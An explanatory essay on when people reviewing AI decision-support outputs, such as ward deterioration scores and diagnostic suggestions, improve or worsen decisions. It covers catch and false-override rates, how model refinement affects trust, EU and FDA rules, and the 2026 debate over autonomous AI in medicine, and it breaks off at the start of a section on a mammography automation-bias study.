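# Who is competent to act on an AI model's output, and how refining the model affects trust

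## From a model's output to a decision

People in hospitals, welfare offices, courts and many other workplaces now make decisions after seeing a computer model's output, which may be a score, a label, an alert, an estimate or a written recommendation. The user, meaning the person who interprets the output, decides whether to act on it. For example, a nurse sees that a patient's risk score has risen and calls a doctor, or a caseworker sees a flag on a benefit claim and decides whether to open an inquiry. How good these decisions are depends on the model, on whether the user can tell a right output from a wrong one, on the user's habits of judgement, and on what the organisation changes in the model after release.

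Researchers asked these questions long before current AI models existed. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare* traces the subject to the Fitts list of the 1950s, eleven statements that assigned judgement, perception and improvisation to people, and speed, computation and replication to machines. In later research on cockpits and automated plants, trust became a central explanation for why operators ignore a reliable system or follow a faulty one. Hospitals had the same problem with rule-based decision aids, such as drug interaction warnings. These aids applied fixed thresholds and did not indicate uncertainty, and, as *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* describes, frequent alerts with low specificity could reduce clinicians' attention and trust.

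### One score, followed to its outcome

For a patient on a general ward, a deterioration score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 means a 70% chance of getting worse only if the model is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 70 in every 100 patients with a score of 0.7 get worse, but a model can go into use without being well calibrated. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* reports on a model that uses the pages hospital staff send one another. About 17% of the cases scoring 0.7 or higher deteriorated within three hours. Among cases scoring 0.9 or higher, only 29% did.

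A badly calibrated score can still rank patients well. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a patient who will deteriorate above one who will not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a ranking alone doesn't determine when to act, so the hospital picks a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. The published rates for the paging model imply about 41 deteriorations in every 1,000 scored cases, and from there one can work out how many missed deteriorations and false alarms each threshold would produce.

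| Alert at or above | Alerts per 1,000 cases | Deteriorations caught | Deteriorations missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 209 | 31 | 10 | 178 |
| 0.7 | 174 | 29 | 12 | 145 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 20 | 21 | 50 |

Raising the alert threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removes about two thirds of the false alerts and nearly doubles the number of missed patients. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many alerts the ward can answer and how much harm a miss does, neither of which can be learned from the model.

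*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Hospital made the same choice for the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that comes with Epic's records software. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 clinical measures. Stanford set the threshold at 65, where its own validation had found precision and recall of 20%, meaning that roughly one in five alerts preceded an escalation of care and one in five escalations was preceded by an alert. Other hospitals cannot assume the same figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the index and found an AUROC of 0.79, but the share of true alerts ranged from 6% at a threshold of 41 in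 one study to 74% at a threshold of 69 in another. The second study covered only Covid patients, about a quarter of whom deteriorated. Some hospitals attach several thresholds to one score. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* examines a Queensland system with tiers that range from more frequent observation to an immediate call to the emergency team.

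At Stanford, the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for the system, reports that nurses there spend most of the day in one unit, while physicians move between many and open the record on mobile devices. The nurse can probably look at the patient within a minute, but the physician, who may be on another floor, may know the treatment plan better.

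They largely decided for themselves what to do next. The alert called for a short joint meeting and a checklist of possible causes but required no particular treatment, so the same score could lead to a blood test, a transfer, closer watching or nothing at all. The step from score to action gets less attention than the model. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) complains that many developers never consider which intervention their model will trigger. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* notes that early-warning tools have often failed to improve outcomes, but cites an exception, a system that pairs its predictions with a dedicated surveillance team and structured follow-up.

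Gallo and colleagues tested whether the Stanford alerts helped by comparing patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with patients who just reached it, because the two groups should differ in little except the alert. The rate of escalation (a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) was 10.4 percentage points lower among patients at the threshold who triggered the alert (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). They found no significant change in deaths. The estimate covers the combined effect of the score, alert and meeting, so a hospital that installs only the score cannot use it to predict its own results. Calls to the response team and transfers to intensive care are also decisions by staff, and an early bedside meeting might replace such a call without changing how ill the patient becomes.

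Finally, the hospital records what happened, and the record may become training data. Suppose a patient with a predicted risk of 0.7 gets fluids early and recovers. The entry now reads "0.7, no deterioration", and a new version trained on it will rate the same signs as less dangerous than they are. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success. They also construct an example of the reverse, in which a model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, doctors therefore withhold a form of life support, the patients die, and the retrained model puts the chance at zero. This model would look accurate throughout, which is why *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that accuracy after deployment does not prove benefit. The developers of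 Scotland's score for emergency admissions had to consider such effects in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, because general practitioners could already see and act on version 3 while the team was building version 4.

### An accurate model and an accurate decision

A model's accuracy and the accuracy of the decisions people make with it need to be measured separately, because so much happens between the score and the outcome that the two can differ widely. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The model alone had a higher AUROC than 78% of them, yet giving them its output did not improve their diagnostic accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight.

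Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found much the same among 223 dermatologists. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with a suggestion that was right in 19 of the 24 cases. The suggestions raised the dermatologists' accuracy by about one percentage point, to 65%. They would have reached 79% by adopting every suggestion. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, and no real patient's care depended on the answers. Even so, the result strongly suggests that the dermatologists failed to use a good deal of correct advice.

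Wrong outputs can mislead clinicians. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the system suggested it and 40% of the time when the system suggested a wrong one. Studies differ on whether AI assistance improves diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians had the right diagnosis among their first three in 75% of cases with AI assistance and 65% without it. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* cites a trial of 50 clinicians that found no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

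By 2026, models do well enough on written tests to change the purpose of a human check. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* states that advanced models match or exceed trained physicians on board examinations in kidney medicine, though it cautions that the evidence relies heavily on multiple-choice questions. If a specialist works through the same written cases as the model and is right less often, the specialist's second opinion may introduce as many errors as it corrects (the next section gives the arithmetic). The specialist's advantage then has to come from something else, such as knowing a fact missing from the record, noticing an incorrect input, or seeing the patient.

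### Three kinds of knowledge

Expertise in acting on a model's output is better divided into three kinds, though people often speak of it as one thing. Domain expertise is knowledge and practice in the field of the decision. Model knowledge is knowing what this particular model was built for, where it errs and what its output means. The third kind is general familiarity with AI.

A ward nurse with twenty years' experience may understand patients but not the model. When she notices that a patient is restless and a bad colour, her worry is useful evidence, since *The fifth vital sign?* reports that nurses' worry predicts deterioration within 24 hours. But she may read a score of 0.7 as a 70% risk, because nobody has told her otherwise. The analyst who tested the score on the hospital's own patients knows that four alerts in five are false and on which wards the score does worst, but he could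 not examine a patient. Even he may have to infer the model's weaknesses from its results, since Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021) point out in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* that much of the Epic index's structure is not public. A new administrator who uses chatbots every day knows that a model can be fluent and wrong, which is a sensible general caution but does not help in deciding whether a particular alert is false.

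Küper and colleagues measured years in dermatology and liking for technology separately. Participants with more years in dermatology relied slightly less on the suggestions, while liking for technology had no detectable effect on trust or reliance. The scales covered technology in general rather than AI, so this finding is only suggestive, but it doesn't support choosing users for their comfort with computers.

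### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that the model will be right or useful, and researchers measure it by asking users. Reliance is the behaviour of following the output in a decision, so measuring it requires watching people decide. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports that 75% of 57 surveyed acute-care clinicians trusted AI for stable ward patients and 47% trusted it for deteriorating ones. These figures measure trust, so they don't show what the same clinicians would do when an alert arrives.

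Trust and reliance are only loosely connected. Among the dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the suggestions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise cites evidence that people accept advice despite reservations about its source. Trust can also grow without good reason. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a dinner party and randomly gave some of them a language model's plan from which the researchers had deleted a key step. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves, although those who relied on it failed to check it thoroughly and missed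 key information.

An organisation wants appropriate reliance, which means that users follow the output when it is right and depart from it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. These definitions are harder to apply to data than they look. The table sorts all 5,352 decisions from Küper and colleagues by whether the first judgement, the output and the final decision were right. It uses the names that Raees and Papangelis list as traditional.

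| First judgement | Output | Final decision | Cases | Traditional name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | Over-reliance |
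| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | Appropriate reliance |

Most of the "appropriate reliance" here consists of dermatologists who already had the right answer and kept it, and they may not have relied on the output at all. For this reason, about half of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a stricter measure that counts only cases where the user and the output first disagreed and one of them was right. When the dermatologists were wrong and the suggestion was right, they switched 10% of the time. When they were right and the suggestion was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time, which means they gave up right answers more often (14%) than wrong ones (10%). On average, they shifted their ratings slightly further towards correct suggestions than towards incorrect ones, but they mostly kept their first answer whatever the output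 was.

One should be careful about carrying such figures over to working professionals, since 20 of those 22 studies tested lay users or crowd workers.

### What counts as refining a model

Organisations usually change a model after release. Here, refinement means any later change to a model's training, data, instructions, threshold or form of output. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists the methods familiar to statisticians: recalibration, which adjusts the scale of the scores; retraining, which fits the model again to newer data; and revision of the model itself. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) considers updates to both the threshold and the model, because either can change which patients get treatment. An organisation can also change a language model's recommendations by rewriting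 the standing instructions that accompany every request, without changing anything else about the model.

The definition is this broad because users work with the model's output, which a small technical change can alter a great deal. If the hospital in the first example raises its threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, the numbers inside the model stay the same, but the nurse gets 70 alerts instead of 174. A larger share of them are true, but the absence of an alert is less reassuring because the system now misses about half of the patients who deteriorate. Recalibration can be just as disruptive. Suppose the hospital corrects the scale so that a score of 0.7 becomes 0.17. The patients' ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a doctor who has learned to worry at 0.7 will see far fewer scores that high, and an alert still set at the old threshold may hardly ever fire.

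## Deciding who may act, and testing them

An organisation that introduces a model has to decide who will judge its output before anyone acts on it. Law in Europe and the United States limits that decision but leaves most of it open, so the organisation needs its own test.

### What the rules require

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, as adopted, required every organisation that provides or deploys an AI system to give its staff, as far as it could, a sufficient level of "AI literacy", taking account of their experience, their training and the setting. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who receives welfare benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The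 design must also allow that person to stay aware of automation bias, which means accepting a wrong output or missing something because the system did not flag it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law, the Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including welfare decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus would have replaced the literacy duty in Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. A deployer should therefore take the wording of that article from the amended Act, not the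 2024 text.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device, depending partly on whether a professional can check the software. By statute, software that gives clinicians recommendations is exempt from device regulation only if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images fails a separate condition and counts as a device however clear its explanations are. The FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, treats independent review largely as a matter of what the developer discloses, such as the software's purpose, inputs, method and supporting data. The agency is also considering a different approach for generative AI. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Owens (2026) reports that an FDA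 discussion paper of August 2026 contemplates assessing such devices much as physicians are evaluated.

Neither set of rules specifies how competent a user must be or how to measure competence. A caseworker who has attended a course, has permission to overrule the model and can explain automation bias may well satisfy Article 26 even if she has never caught a wrong output. Article 14 mentions the danger of accepting wrong outputs but not the danger of rejecting right ones. The American exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, not on how often they do so or whether it leads them to the right decision. Neither set of rules requires anyone to test whether the model and the user together decide better than the model alone.

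### Information, time and authority

A user can correct a wrong output only if they have a reason to doubt it, enough time to check it, and the authority to decide differently.

A user usually catches a model's error because she has information the model lacks. For example, a caseworker may know that the two addresses behind a fraud flag belong to separated parents who share the care of a child. A user who has only the model's inputs can still help if she has knowledge the model lacks about some recognisable kind of case. The organisation should be able to say which kind, because otherwise it has little reason to expect her to catch errors.

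The organisation can estimate before launch how much time staff will need to check alerts. The hospital paging model produces 174 alerts per 1,000 cases at a threshold of 0.7 and 70 at 0.9. If a proper bedside check takes ten minutes, nurses will need 29 hours to check the alerts at the lower threshold and just under 12 at the higher one. If a ward has only 12 hours available and keeps the lower threshold, its nurses will have about four minutes per alert, so they will either hurry or choose which alerts to ignore.

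Authority is harder to judge from a written policy because a user may be allowed to depart from the output but still be discouraged from doing so. Suppose a benefits office requires a caseworker to give a written justification only when she disagrees with the model. If she has forty files open and a mild doubt about one of them, she'll probably let the output stand. If everyone in the office does the same, its decisions will be exactly as accurate as the model's, even though the office pays caseworkers to check them.

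### When a user improves on the model

Even a user with information, time and authority can make decisions worse. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong outputs that the user replaces with a right decision. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs that the user replaces with a wrong decision. Right decisions then come from the right outputs that the user leaves alone and the wrong outputs that the user corrects, so the joint accuracy of model and user is

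a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting *a* leaves (1 − a)c − af, the errors the user removes minus the errors the user adds. The user improves on the model only if this difference is positive, which is the same as

c / f > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. It is 4 for a model that is right 80% of the time, so the user has to be more than four times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a correct one. It is 11.5 for a model that is right 92% of the time.

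A user who catches 40% of wrong outputs and overrides 5% of right ones has a *c*/*f* ratio of 8. The table shows what this user's results would be over 1,000 cases with four models.

| Model accuracy | Right with the model alone | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong outputs corrected | Right with model and user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 80 | 840 |
| 0.889 | 889 | 44 | 44 | 889 |
| 0.92 | 920 | 46 | 32 | 906 |
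| 0.999 | 999 | 50 | fewer than 1 | 949 |

The user adds 40 right decisions when working with the 80% model, but the same behavior with the 92% model reduces the total by 14. Patients still do better with the user and the improved model, which together make 906 right decisions instead of 840. A hospital that compares only its results before and after the improvement will see progress, but it will miss that the improved model alone would have reached 920.

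The same arithmetic applies to a specialist who is right less often than the model. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a test on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department, in which OpenAI's o1-preview, a language model from 2024, reached the exact or a very close diagnosis 67% of the time. The two attending doctors did so 55% and 50% of the time. Suppose the better doctor and the model make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 cases, the model would be right and the doctor wrong in about 302, and the doctor right and the model wrong in about 182. If the doctor always preferred his own answer, he would lose the 302 and gain the 182, and joint accuracy would fall to his own 55%. But if he could partly tell when he was right, he might insist on his answer in 60% of the 182 cases and only 20% of the 302. He would then correct 109 outputs and spoil 60, and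 joint accuracy would rise to 72%, higher than either alone. A less accurate user can therefore improve on the model by choosing when to overrule it. In practice, doctors and models probably find many of the same cases hard, which would leave the doctor fewer errors to correct.

These calculations assume that *c* and *f* stay the same when the model changes, but either could change. Raising the model's accuracy from 80% to 92% removes 120 of its 200 errors. The user in the table had caught 80 of the 200 and missed 120. If the refinement removed the 120 that the user missed, the user would now catch every remaining error and the pair would get 954 cases right. If it removed the 80 that the user caught and 40 others, the user would catch nothing and the pair would get 874 right. The catch rate seems more likely to fall than to rise, because users tend to report the errors they can see and developers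 can fix what users report.

With a better model, users may also override less, which lowers *f*, and check less carefully, which lowers *c*. If *f* falls to 0.02 and *c* stays at 0.40, the pair gets 934 right with the 92% model, and the user is helping again. If *c* also falls to 0.20, the pair gets 918 right, slightly fewer than the model alone. An organisation can't tell which has happened from the new version's accuracy, so it has to measure the users again.

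The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. On a ward, sending a nurse to a stable patient does far less harm than leaving a deteriorating one alone. If correcting a wrong output prevents *G* times as much harm as spoiling a right one causes, the user helps when *c*/*f* exceeds a/(1 − a) divided by *G*. With the 92% model, the user in the table reduces total harm once *G* is above about 1.4. A hospital could reasonably keep that user for alerts where she tends to catch the dangerous mistake.

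The organisation may not need her to check every case, either. Suppose the 92% model is right in 98% of 700 routine cases and 78% of 300 unusual ones. If she reviews only the unusual cases, 935 of the 1,000 decisions are correct, compared with 906 when she reviews everything. This works only if the organisation can recognise the unusual cases in advance, for example because the model has done badly before on that group of patients.

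### Measuring catches and false overrides

To estimate *c* and *f*, the organisation gives users cases whose right answers it knows. For each case it records the user's first judgement, then shows the output, then records the final decision. Raees and Papangelis count 20 studies that used this order and four that showed the output from the start, with some doing both.

The output and the final decision are enough to calculate *c* and *f*. The first judgement helps explain them, through the two rates that make up the stricter measure of appropriate reliance:

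- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the output, out of all those where the user was wrong at first and the model was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the user kept the first judgement, out of all those where the user was right at first and the model was wrong.

The 223 dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested show why the extra measures are useful. Counting all their decisions, they ended with the right answer on 490 of 1,115 wrong suggestions, so *c* was 0.44. They ended with a wrong answer on 1,251 of 4,237 right suggestions, so *f* was 0.30. Their ratio was therefore 1.5, and with suggestions that were right in 19 of 24 cases they needed more than 3.8. From *c* and *f* alone, one might conclude that the suggestions confused them. But in 1,245 of the 1,251 spoiled cases, the dermatologist had been wrong at the start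 and stayed wrong. Their weakness was relative AI reliance, at only 10%. Training these doctors to be more sceptical of the model would make the problem worse. (Some of the high *f* comes from the strict scoring.)

Asking users for a first judgement can change the result, since people may defend an answer they have just written down. On a real ward, users see the alert before they make a judgement. A careful organisation would therefore show users the output from the start in some of the cases, and calculate *c* and *f* from those. It can use the remaining cases, where users record a first judgement before seeing the output, to find the reasons for those rates.

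The test also has to contain enough wrong outputs. If the model is right 92% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 cases will include only about 80 errors, so the organisation will probably have to add more. It should take them from the model's own past mistakes, because invented errors may be easier to spot. Adding too many would distort the test, because users who notice that every second output is wrong will become more suspicious than they are at work, which raises both *c* and *f*.

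Even 80 wrong outputs give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. For a measured catch rate of 0.40, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 80), or about 0.11, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.29 and 0.51. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 takes about 370 wrong outputs.

The estimate of *f* matters even more when the model is accurate. In 1,000 cases with the 92% model, *f* applies to 920 outputs and *c* to only 80, so an error of 0.01 in *f* changes the result as much as an error of 0.115 in *c*. Suppose the test contains 320 right outputs as well as the 80 wrong ones. For the 80% model, it would show that the user adds 40 right decisions per 1,000, give or take 29, which is enough to conclude that the user helps. For the 92% model, it would show a loss of 14, give or take 24, so the organisation still wouldn't know whether the user helps or harms. The test would need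 around 1,300 right outputs to settle this.

Few people will sit through that many cases, so these figures can usually describe only a group of users. Even for a group they are optimistic, because one person's decisions tend to be alike and so provide less information than decisions by different people. A short individual test can identify someone who accepts or rejects everything, but it cannot rank colleagues, and a hospital that used the score to license staff would be deciding largely by luck. On a test with ten wrong outputs, a user whose true catch rate is 0.40 will catch two or fewer about 17% of the time and six or more about as often.

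Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, build a larger set of measures from the same kind of records. They applied these measures to four medical studies, which covered 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions and included the reading of MRI scans, electrocardiograms and X-rays. They mainly criticize agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's output, which researchers often use to measure reliance. Agreement was as high as 81% in their data, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied widely between the studies. Like the traditional definition of appropriate reliance, agreement includes clinicians who would have given the same answer without the AI.

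They define influence as the capacity of an output to change a user's decision or the user's opinion of that decision, including the user's confidence in an answer that stays the same. For instance, their framework gives credit when a user becomes less confident in a wrong answer that the model also gives. This is useful in medicine, where a less confident doctor may order another test, but it depends on users reporting their confidence honestly.

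Two of their measures capture opposite mistakes. The automation bias measure compares the odds that users abandon a right answer for a wrong output with the odds that they keep it. The self-anchoring measure compares the odds that users keep a wrong answer when the output is right with the odds that they switch. For both, a value above 1 means that the harmful response is more common. Self-anchoring in the MRI study was 6.94, and the team concludes that it undermined the AI's potential benefit. The same calculation for Küper's dermatologists gives about 11 for self-anchoring and about 0.16 for automation bias, so the MRI readers were not unusual in keeping their own answers.

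Campagner and colleagues, whose participants ranged from trainees to sub-specialists, want organisations to use such results to choose the type of AI that suits each group of users. That seems sensible for deciding what to fix. But to decide whether a group should review the output at all, a hospital also has to compare the group's *c* and *f* with the model's accuracy, because readers with strong self-anchoring could improve on a poor model but make the results of a good one worse.

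### The dispute over autonomous AI in medicine

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay that proposes removing doctors from some of these decisions. In it, Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla argue that language models already rival or outperform physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They predict that by 2030 AI will probably be ready to do some, and perhaps many, of these tasks alone in practice, and that doctors who supervise it will tend to make its decisions worse.

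Both sides of the dispute have something to gain. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual clinic whose chief executive is Neal Khosla. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Curai keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. The American Medical Association (AMA), which opposes the essay, represents doctors, whose work is at stake. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs; Docs upset*, Prasad responds to complaints about the authors' investments by saying that most essays in the journal come from people who profit from what they recommend. This is a fair point about the journal, but it is no reason to check the evidence less carefully.

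Much of that evidence compares models with doctors working alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main studies. In one, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A trial with real patients found that people with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

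Two reviews provide evidence about supervision. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, found that combining people with AI improved results when the people alone did better than the AI alone, and worsened them when the AI did better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone or the best clinicians. The essay offers two possible causes as explanations. Algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a model that outperforms them, raises *f*, and deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice, lowers *c* over time.

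In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel said that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors, and that the better it gets, the more likely a correction is to be an error. The formula supports this. Of the corrections that change whether the decision is right, the user in the table gets a third wrong with the 80% model, 59% with the 92% model and 99% with the 99.9% model. To improve on the 99.9% model's decisions, a user who catches 40% of wrong outputs would have to spoil fewer than about one right output in 2,500, which hardly anyone could do in routine work.

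But the models in the diagnostic studies he relies on are far less than 99.9% accurate. For a model that is right 60% of the time, like o3 on the complex cases, *c*/*f* only has to exceed 1.5. A doctor with a catch rate of 0.40 and a false-override rate of 0.05 would raise joint accuracy to 73%. Doctors probably couldn't reach that catch rate on such hard cases, since those in the comparison seldom found the diagnosis themselves. With a catch rate of 0.10, they would help only if they overrode fewer than 7% of the right outputs. The essay may be right about these cases too, but comparing a model with unaided doctors can't show that, because the comparison measures neither *c* nor *f*.

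The meta-analysis is better evidence because it includes results for people and AI working together, but the essay draws too general a rule from it. An average decline means that, in the experiments where AI was better alone, participants typically fell below the break-even ratio. Some groups of users may not, and an employer may find such people by testing its staff. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a May 2026 comment in BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI. It adds that such tasks do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

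The most important factual disagreement is over how far the findings apply to real patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol, quoted by Southwick, objects that the studies did not come from real-world medicine and that the claim therefore "remains unproven". The essay concedes that few of the studies took place in real clinical settings, and blames current rules on liability, regulation and payment for making such studies hard to run. According to TecnoAndroid, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, complained that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that some did not support the thesis. He also pointed to research in which most patients failed to communicate effectively with language models. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the prediction was about the next four years.

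How well patients communicate matters for the formula because a model's accuracy depends on the information it receives. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler that discusses this at length. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees with them that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a curated set of facts. He had cited an Oxford study in which models diagnosed much less well when lay people described the case to them than when they received a written summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the lay people in that study were passing on somebody else's symptoms from a script and might turn the worst headache of a patient's life into a bad headache, whereas real patients would describe their own pain. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't establish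 that real patients would do well.

Their best example is a study of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, and the physician, who could see the recommendation, then made another. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. If that is right, the physicians on those visits were below the break-even ratio, with real patients and information that the AI had collected itself. However, the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, so the result may reflect this more than their judgement. The study also compared the quality of recommendations, which may differ from what happened to the patients. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, also urges caution, based on decades of work on improving hospital quality, a field that measures processes and outcomes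 separately.

The AMA's position is partly about what medicine is. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which emphasises an assistive role, according to its *Artificial intelligence vs. augmented intelligence*. Whyte told Owens that physicians have to be in the loop and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test is practising medicine. In the same week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework for the physician's role. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* lists its five responsibilities, which include keeping patients' trust, exercising clinical judgement and making decisions that fit a patient's goals.

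Requiring a physician in the loop does not always improve accuracy. For some combinations of *a*, *c* and *f*, the physician introduces more errors than they correct. Whyte's question about chest pain concerns what patients want, which may be a good reason to provide a doctor but does not show that the doctor's decision will be better.

The AMA has a stronger case where the right decision depends on the patient. Suppose a model chooses the textbook treatment 92% of the time, but in 15% of cases something missing from the record, such as a patient's fear of a side effect, changes which treatment is right. If the model gets all of those cases wrong, its real accuracy is 78%. The user who was a hindrance when the model was 92% accurate now raises joint accuracy to 83%, and a doctor who talks to the patient might do better still. This advantage lasts only while the doctor learns things the model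 does not. Emanuel and Baker-Butler point to a Google system that questioned actors playing patients. Expert physicians gave it a favourable rating for drawing out the patients' complaints in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human physicians. If systems come to do as well with real patients and their preferences, the doctor will lose much of this advantage.

A third position separates accountability from accuracy. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, accept in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that clinicians must nevertheless remain accountable for treatment, because AI cannot accept risk or own an outcome, however accurate it becomes. The formula neither supports nor refutes this, but a hospital can use it to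 estimate the effect on accuracy. If the accountable doctor is the user in the table and the model is right 92% of the time, having her review every decision results in 14 fewer right decisions per 1,000. The hospital could reduce that loss by making her answerable for the treatment but asking her to depart from the output only when she has specific information that the model lacks.

The AMA has since moved towards testing. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes guidance that the association issued on 13 October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical functions. The guidance's central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", and it allows authority and oversight to change as performance or risk changes. Under the guidance, providers should ask what function the AI performs, what evidence supports it, what happens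 if it fails, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the result. They should assign that responsibility according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. An AI system might then act alone on insulin doses while a doctor still decides on chemotherapy. The guidance is not binding, and a hospital that adopts it will have to decide how much evidence to require for both the AI and the supervising doctor.

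## How far expertise protects against wrong outputs

Experienced users generally catch more wrong outputs than beginners, but even specialists accept many. How much their experience helps depends partly on whether they have knowledge that the model lacks.

### Radiologists and a simulated model

In the best-known study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next, and a computer system showed them its suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

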